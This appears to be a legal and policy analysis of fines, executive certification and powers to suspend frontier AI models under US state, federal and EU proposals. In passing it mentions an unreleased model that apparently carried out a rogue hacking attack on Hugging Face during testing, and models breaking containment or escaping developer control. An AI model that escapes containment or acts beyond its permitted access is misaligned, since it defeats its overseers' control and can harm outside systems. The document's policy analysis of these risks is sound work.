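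Moderate fines also work better under the same-day rule. If reports were due a month before release, penalties would have to be far larger, because every developer could gain a month of sales by ignoring the deadline.

### Costs beyond the fine

This simple form of Becker's condition assumes that the fine is the only cost of a breach. A developer may also lose customers and the trust of its investors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the public learns of the skipped test, whether or not a court imposes a fine, and that the bad publicity would cost the developer $80 million. The expected loss from publicity is then $40 million, so the expected fine only has to exceed the remaining $10 million of the gain. The fine itself must exceed about $33 million, a fifth of the earlier figure but still far above the state caps.

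Concern for reputation can also lead developers to hide alarming test results, because reporting them may drive customers away, while hiding them does so only if somebody finds out. This concern has also not been enough to make AI companies fully document that they keep their voluntary commitments to the White House.

Investors may react more strongly than customers. If a company is worth $100 billion, a 0.1% fall in its value costs shareholders $100 million, a hundred times California's maximum penalty. But investors might welcome a company that launches before its rivals and pays a small fine. They are more likely to object if a breach suggests that management has misled them too.

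If a business customer has made compliance with the law a condition of its purchase, a proven violation of SB 53 could also let that customer cancel the contract or claim damages. This risk would be greater for a developer that sells mainly to hospitals and banks than for one that sells subscriptions to the public.

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can cost a company more than any fine in the state laws. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. SB 53's penalty section provides only for a fine, which may be another reason the state sued under a different law. Such an order also protects the public directly, whereas a fine does so only if the company changes its behaviour.

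Developers also deal with the same officials repeatedly. A company that misleads an attorney general about one release can expect more questions about the next, and officials in other states will notice. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT when California filed its case. Such scrutiny gives a developer good reason to protect its credibility, though one already fighting that many lawsuits may feel it has little goodwill left to lose.

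Courts and regulators also make mistakes, which weakens deterrence. If a developer that obeys the law still has a 5% chance of being fined, obeying reduces its risk only from 30% to 5%. To outweigh a $50 million gain, the fine must then exceed $50 million / 0.25, or $200 million. Vague rules make such mistakes more likely, so a legislature can strengthen deterrence by writing the duty more clearly, without raising the fine.

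### Starting small and escalating

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the best-known case for graduated enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes a pyramid of sanctions. A regulator starts with advice and persuasion. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings and fines towards criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. When the company starts to comply, the regulator can move back down. The severe sanctions at the top should make most companies cooperate long before the regulator needs to use them.

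This approach suits reporting duties because many breaches will be honest mistakes about new rules. A developer that expects help with a mistake is more likely to admit it than one that expects an immediate lawsuit. The approach also lets officials save their limited staff for companies that resist. If a transparency report is missing, an authority could call the developer on launch day, publish a formal notice two days later and begin daily fines on the fifth day. The authority should calculate the fines from the day of release, so that the developer gains nothing by waiting for the notice.

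The enforcement pyramid fails if its most severe sanctions aren't credible. California's cap is the same for a first breach and a tenth, while New York and Illinois cap penalties at $3 million per violation. A penalty that started at $1 million and tripled with each breach would reach $243 million on the sixth, enough to deter the skipped test in the example. The European Union has stronger sanctions available because it can combine fines of up to 3% of turnover with powers over the model's release.

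Critics of gradual enforcement object that small early penalties lead companies to treat a fine as a fee. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports this effect among parents at day-care centres in Israel. When some centres introduced a small fine for collecting children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have begun to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers.

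A frontier developer is more likely than those parents to make this calculation deliberately. If the penalty for a first breach is at most $1 million, the developer can save that breach for the launch where it gains most from skipping a test. That may also be the launch where the test matters most, because a developer has more reason to skip a test when it fears the result. A regulator that always starts at the bottom of the pyramid would let every developer commit one breach for a small penalty.

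An authority should use graduated enforcement, in which penalties rise with repeated breaches, only for less serious breaches. If a report is late but accurate, the authority can start with a telephone call. If a developer hides a dangerous test result, the authority should seek a severe penalty the first time. Repetition is a poor measure of seriousness because a single release could cause the harm that the law is meant to prevent.

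### Daily fines, turnover-based fines and executive certification

#### Daily fines

A daily fine works best against a breach that everyone can see and the developer can end at any time, such as a missing report, because each day of delay adds to the fine. It does little about a false report, because the developer doesn't have to pay until somebody discovers the falsehood. Until then, the potential fine keeps growing, which may give the developer even more reason to hide the truth.

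The daily fine has to exceed the developer's daily gain divided by the chance of a penalty. If staying on the market without a report is worth $2 million a day and the chance of a penalty is 0.9, the fine must exceed about $2.2 million a day. New York and Illinois charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. That comes to $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although both states can add other penalties.

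The European Commission has used large daily fines to obtain documents from a technology company. In 2004, it ordered Microsoft to give rivals complete and accurate information on how its server software communicated with other programs. It later found the information inadequate, and in July 2006 it fined the company €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days. The wider dispute continued until October 2007. A very large company can evidently tolerate fines of €1.5 million a day for months, especially while it argues that its documents are already good enough.

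The Commission may not have the power to impose daily fines for a missing Model Report. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors that determine the amount, but it only empowers the Commission to impose fines. The Commission can still consider how long a breach lasted when it sets a fine. If EU legislators want a daily penalty, they should add an explicit power to impose one.

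#### Turnover-based fines

A fine based on turnover rises with a company's size, so the law does not need regular amendment. But turnover can be a poor measure of what a company gains from a breach. With a ceiling of 3% of turnover, a group with $400 billion in sales, mostly from advertising or shopping, could be fined up to $12 billion even if its AI model earned little. An independent developer with $1 billion in sales could be fined at most $30 million, even if investors had given it many times that amount to win the market.

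The choice of year matters too, because AI companies can grow quickly. Article 101 refers to turnover in the "preceding financial year" without specifying whether this precedes the breach or the Commission's decision. If a company's turnover grows from $5 billion to $20 billion in a year, the ceiling could be $150 million or $600 million. The lower figure would be slightly too small to deter the skipped test. An American law could avoid both problems by setting the ceiling at a share of turnover or a multiple of the gain from the breach, whichever is higher.

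#### Certification by executives

Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine, while the executive who approved an early launch may already have collected a bonus for it. Personal certification addresses this by requiring a named executive to sign a statement that the report is accurate and complete. The executive then has a reason to question the staff before signing, and can't easily claim later that nobody in charge had read the report. None of the three state acts requires an executive to sign the transparency report.

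After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a publicly traded company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, with higher maximums for a wilful offence.

Requiring executives to certify financial reports doesn't seem to make them easy to convict. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over its accounting fraud. Prosecutors still had to prove what he knew. It is also difficult to measure how much certification improved financial reporting, because the same act introduced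 stricter auditing and internal controls.

States can sue executives even without a certification rule. In June 2026, Florida sued Sam Altman personally, along with OpenAI, over the safety of ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, which is largely symbolic for a wealthy executive unless the court finds a great many violations. Certification would simplify a case about a false safety report, because the executive would have vouched for a specific document on a specific date.

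An executive who fears prosecution might delay a useful model or approve only a vague report. The legislature can reduce that risk by limiting the certification to facts the company can check: that it ran every test it promised in its framework, that the report includes every material result, and that the signer asked the safety team about omissions. It shouldn't require anyone to certify that a model is safe, because no executive can honestly guarantee that. The signer should be the person with the authority to postpone the launch. Otherwise, the company could give the job to a junior manager who can't act on what the safety team says.

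## Powers to block or suspend a release

A blocking power lets an authority or a court stop a release, or end one that has begun, whereas a fine punishes the developer after customers have the model.

Officials might block or suspend a release because a required report is missing, or because the evidence shows that the model is dangerous. A missing report is easy to prove, and the developer can end the ban within days by publishing it, so a mistaken block loses the company a few days of sales. To show that a model is dangerous, officials must estimate how likely a disaster is, and the developer may need months to make the model safer. A mistaken block on this ground may lose the company its lead over rivals, but mistakenly allowing the release may lead to deaths.

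### Blocking over a missing report

SB 53 provides only for fines, so a California court can't use it to take a model off the market for lacking a transparency report. New York and Illinois forbid a large frontier developer to operate without a current disclosure statement, but that statement only registers the company.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, would go further. Like the state laws, it would require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a model. If a developer failed to do so, the US Attorney General could sue for a fine and "an injunction ensuring compliance". State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the federal reports could also sue.

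The bill doesn't specify whether such an injunction could suspend a model that is already on sale. A judge could reasonably decide that it could, because the breach is deploying the model without a report. If the judge only ordered the company to publish a report, the company could keep selling the model while writing one.

Suspension would remove most of the profit from ignoring the deadline, but it would also encourage developers to file a report even if it was thin. A judge can see in minutes that a report is missing, but may need experts to decide that a summary is inadequate. So a legislature should make suspension automatic only when the report is missing or leaves out a required subject, and the suspension should end as soon as the developer files what was missing.

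### Europe's power to restrict or withdraw a model

Of the four reporting laws, only the EU's gives an authority power over a release. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a provider meet its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It may request steps to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

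The clause on withdrawal has no such test, so the Commission could in principle use it against a provider that refuses to document its model, whether or not the model is dangerous. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and withdrawing a widely used model over an incomplete document would probably not be.

The procedure isn't designed for emergencies. Evaluating a model takes time, and the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Article 93 sets no deadline for either step. A provider that refuses the request risks a fine, but the AI Act gives the Commission no means of switching off the model directly. The provider can challenge a binding measure in the EU's courts, but must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends it. The Commission does not appear to have asked any provider to withdraw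 a model so far.

### New York's abandoned release ban

The first version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Mondaq, critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or a model's own criminal conduct. Developers had to test for this risk before release, but the act set no numerical threshold for an unreasonable risk.

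This ban did not require developers to obtain a licence, so the developer would have made the first judgment, and the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that it was wrong. Suppose a developer estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model would enable an attack killing 1,000 people. That is an average of 0.1 deaths a year, which a court might compare with the model's benefits or with the danger from models already on sale. Judges routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases, but they usually have past accidents to learn from.

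The March 2026 amendment dropped the ban before it took effect. A developer in New York will be able to release a model that it honestly describes as dangerous if its own safety framework allows the release.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The United States has no law designed to stop a dangerous model, but the federal government has already stopped two Anthropic models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports Anthropic's account that access to the models ended on June 12, 2026, because of restrictions under US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access returned on July 1. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, these were the company's most advanced models.

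Export controls restrict the transfer of technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Officials can impose them without showing that a model is about to cause a disaster, publishing their evidence or telling the company what to fix. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge a federal agency in court. If the June restrictions rested on the Export Control Reform Act, as seems likely, Anthropic was unlikely to get a quick ruling.

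Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that the government can already take a model down first and argue about it later, but in an ad hoc way. He gives Fable 5 as the example and says the episode damaged relations with US allies and the reliability of American technology. He would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge.

State courts are another route. California is using consumer and nuisance law to ask a court to change OpenAI's practices, and Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI want a ban on further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. These laws don't mention AI, and the states would have to prove their cases, but a judge who agreed with them could stop work that no reporting law covers.

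### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would create a separate power for dangerous models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", in these steps:

1. An outside evaluator that finds such a risk at one of the largest developers refers the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
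2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
3. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
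4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. Before then, the Secretary can issue a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal District Court for the District of Columbia. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0 and the company waits until day 10 to request a hearing, the decision is due by day 40. The Secretary then has until day 45 to issue a final order. If the company requests the hearing on day 0, the decision is due by day 30 and the provisional order lapses within a week of the decision. A company that expects to win should therefore request a hearing at once.

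No court can review the evidence for a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, although a company can still argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, no judge considers whether it was justified. A company earning $2 million a day from the model would lose $90 million over 45 days. One delay may be enough to ruin a launch, even though the Secretary can't repeat the order unless the facts are materially different.

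The court can overturn a final order if the Secretary ignored important evidence or gave no rational explanation, but not just because the judge would have weighed the risk differently.

#### What "imminent" means

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and it defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that could be years away. On that reading, the Secretary could act against a model that might eventually help someone build a weapon.

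A court might instead require the disaster to be imminent. The Secretary could then be unable to suspend a model even if an outside evaluator had concluded that its expected benefits don't outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the test evaluators use. Congress should specify which reading it wants before a company and the government dispute it in an emergency.

#### What an order can cover

An order can apply to development and internal use as well as release, so the Secretary could have used it against an unreleased prototype like the one in the Hugging Face attack. It can also be narrow, for example by closing access to one group of users or allowing the model only with a particular safeguard. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company couldn't escape the order by retraining the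 model slightly and renaming it.

The Secretary must state the conditions for lifting the order and must lift it once the company meets them. A company can apply at any time to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that gives the decision to the Department of Homeland Security. The bill, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would give them 15 days to report certain incidents. After a report, the department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and could make the company slow its system or switch it off.

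The requirement to keep a working off switch is useful because an order achieves nothing if the company can't carry it out. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it, because the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

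### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on October 16, 2026, that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft of a federal safety law. According to CNA, the draft would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine a developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft, they would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask the federal District Court in Washington to suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

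The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that Commerce could not shut down a model by itself and that the draft bars other federal agencies from doing so.

#### The critics

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with going further than other laboratories. But in comments collected on thezvi, he judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important ways. Commerce would have almost no power to write detailed rules, while the FRONTIER Act requires minimum standards for safety frameworks within 180 days. Commerce would also have to win in court before using its emergency power. Bullock would have licensed the evaluators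 too, because developers might otherwise hire whichever was cheapest and least demanding.

Nathan Calvin of Encode objected most strongly to what Commerce would have to prove. By his account, the head of the agency must explain in detail why nothing short of suspension would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge need not defer to that explanation. The judge must also consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, but the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

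Calvin also read the draft as stopping state courts from suspending a model to protect people from imminent catastrophe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, similarly concludes that the draft arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Hashim's conclusion is convincing for state courts, but at the federal level it depends on whether export controls would remain available.

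Some critics also consider the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion too high. But the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, and both proposals take them from California, so the threshold doesn't explain why one is weaker. Commerce can also act before anyone dies, because the figures describe the harm that a model threatens to cause. The proposals differ more in the dangers they cover, since the FRONTIER Act also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as murder or extortion that a model commits without human oversight.

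#### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement reproduced on thezvi. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the proposal to court orders against urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. The last claim appears to conflict with reports that no other agency could suspend a model, unless the draft bars other agencies only from suspending models over catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act does.

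Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He also noted that under the workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Such an order lasts at most five days. If Anthropic's bill let a judge suspend a model for a few days on limited evidence before holding a full hearing, that would resolve much of the objection about speed.

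Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on October 20 that the company would revise the draft. Cimino's most definite promise was that the new text would make clearer that states can set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said Anthropic was working on stricter incident reporting, requirements for evaluators, and ways to stop companies from seeking out lenient ones. He was open to changing the casualty threshold, but on the burden of proof for blocking a model, he offered only to continue the discussion.

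Cimino pointed to changes made after the summer's incidents. The draft lets a court halt internal use and requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The reporting rule appears to cover the Hugging Face attack, which California's law did not.

### The powers compared

| Power | Who decides | Evidence required | Speed | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
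| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Measure is necessary and appropriate; prior evaluation for steps to reduce a risk | No deadline | EU courts, after the decision |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Federal government | No finding of catastrophic risk | Immediate | Very limited |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination; written finding for a final order | Immediate | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
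| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A reported incident, followed by consultation | Up to 15 days for the report | Probably the ordinary rules for challenging an agency |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Detailed proof of imminent risk and of the lack of alternatives | Depends on the court | Before the order |

### The danger of political misuse

Anthropic has reason to worry about a power that one official can use alone. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic was fighting that blacklisting in court when it published the policy framework behind its draft in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Bullock acknowledged that the two provisions Anthropic had weakened are the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. The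 company also objected to an ongoing injunction power for Commerce in a separate Senate draft, according to Punchbowl reporting relayed by Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*.

An official might be able to pressure a company without issuing an order. For example, the official could privately warn the company that it faces a 45-day suspension unless it drops a lawsuit. If the company gave in, a court would have no order to examine. A company about to launch a model or sell shares would be especially vulnerable to such a threat.

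The FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. The Secretary must give written reasons, notify Congress within three days and show the company the evidence at a hearing. However, the Secretary decides the outcome of the hearing, and courts can't intervene until later. Congress could keep the immediate order but let a judge review the evidence within, say, five days, with the model suspended in the meantime. Officials could still act as fast as the bill allows, and a company with a good case would be delayed by days instead of weeks.

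The absence of such a law doesn't protect a disfavoured company either, as the June suspension shows. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government, including the President, could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure, and a company could sue over any attempt to bypass it. But officials could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and use export controls again. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit the use of export controls against models already on sale in the United States, which it might reasonably hesitate to do.

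### Which state duties the federal bills would displace

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would displace state rules in the same areas. The table shows how the two proposals would affect the state duties, using the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

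| State duty | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and transparency report | Displaced by federal versions | Displaced by federal versions |
| Incident report | Displaced; report to Commerce within 72 hours | Displaced; report to Commerce |
| Periodic summary of risks from internal use | Displaced by a federal version | Probably displaced |
| Illinois audit | Displaced by a yearly federal audit, with extra assessments for the largest developers | Displaced by periodic evaluations |
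| Disclosure statement in New York and Illinois | Probably displaced by federal registration | Unclear |
| Whistleblower protection | Probably survives | Survives, according to Cimino |

A state could argue that its existing duties survive because they aren't "new". But the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the clause, so Congress would do better to say in the text whether existing duties survive.

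The federal incident rule would be stronger than California's in some respects. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and their reports would have to cover any loss of control or unauthorised access to model weights, even if nobody was hurt. But as worded, the bill could end state duties months before federal ones replaced them. The preemption clause has no delayed start date, while developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks and Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Congress should keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

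An earlier draft from the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have gone further by preempting state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The case for preemption is that one set of rules costs less to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about a few reporting duties for the largest developers.

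#### A federal floor

On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. The federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would probably replace California's 15-day deadline. If Massachusetts enacted its proposal for outside evaluations every 120 days, that requirement could remain in force, because the FRONTIER Act requires an assessment of the largest developers only every six months.

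Other comparisons would be harder. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent $300 million on AI over three years would be a large frontier developer in California, but not under the bill as introduced, which requires at least $1 billion in AI spending over that period. For this company, SB 53 is stricter about safety frameworks but more lenient about incident deadlines. The revised text will have to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or individual rules.

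### The bills in early December 2026

Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by December 1. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its sponsors had not released the full revised text by November 29. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, although Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended. Anthropic's proposal was a discussion draft, and no member appears to have introduced it. Punchbowl reported that the Senate draft, by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had stalled over Anthropic's objections.

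Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will have to start again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and many of them oppose weakening state safeguards. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. President Trump can still veto any bill they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain under divided government.
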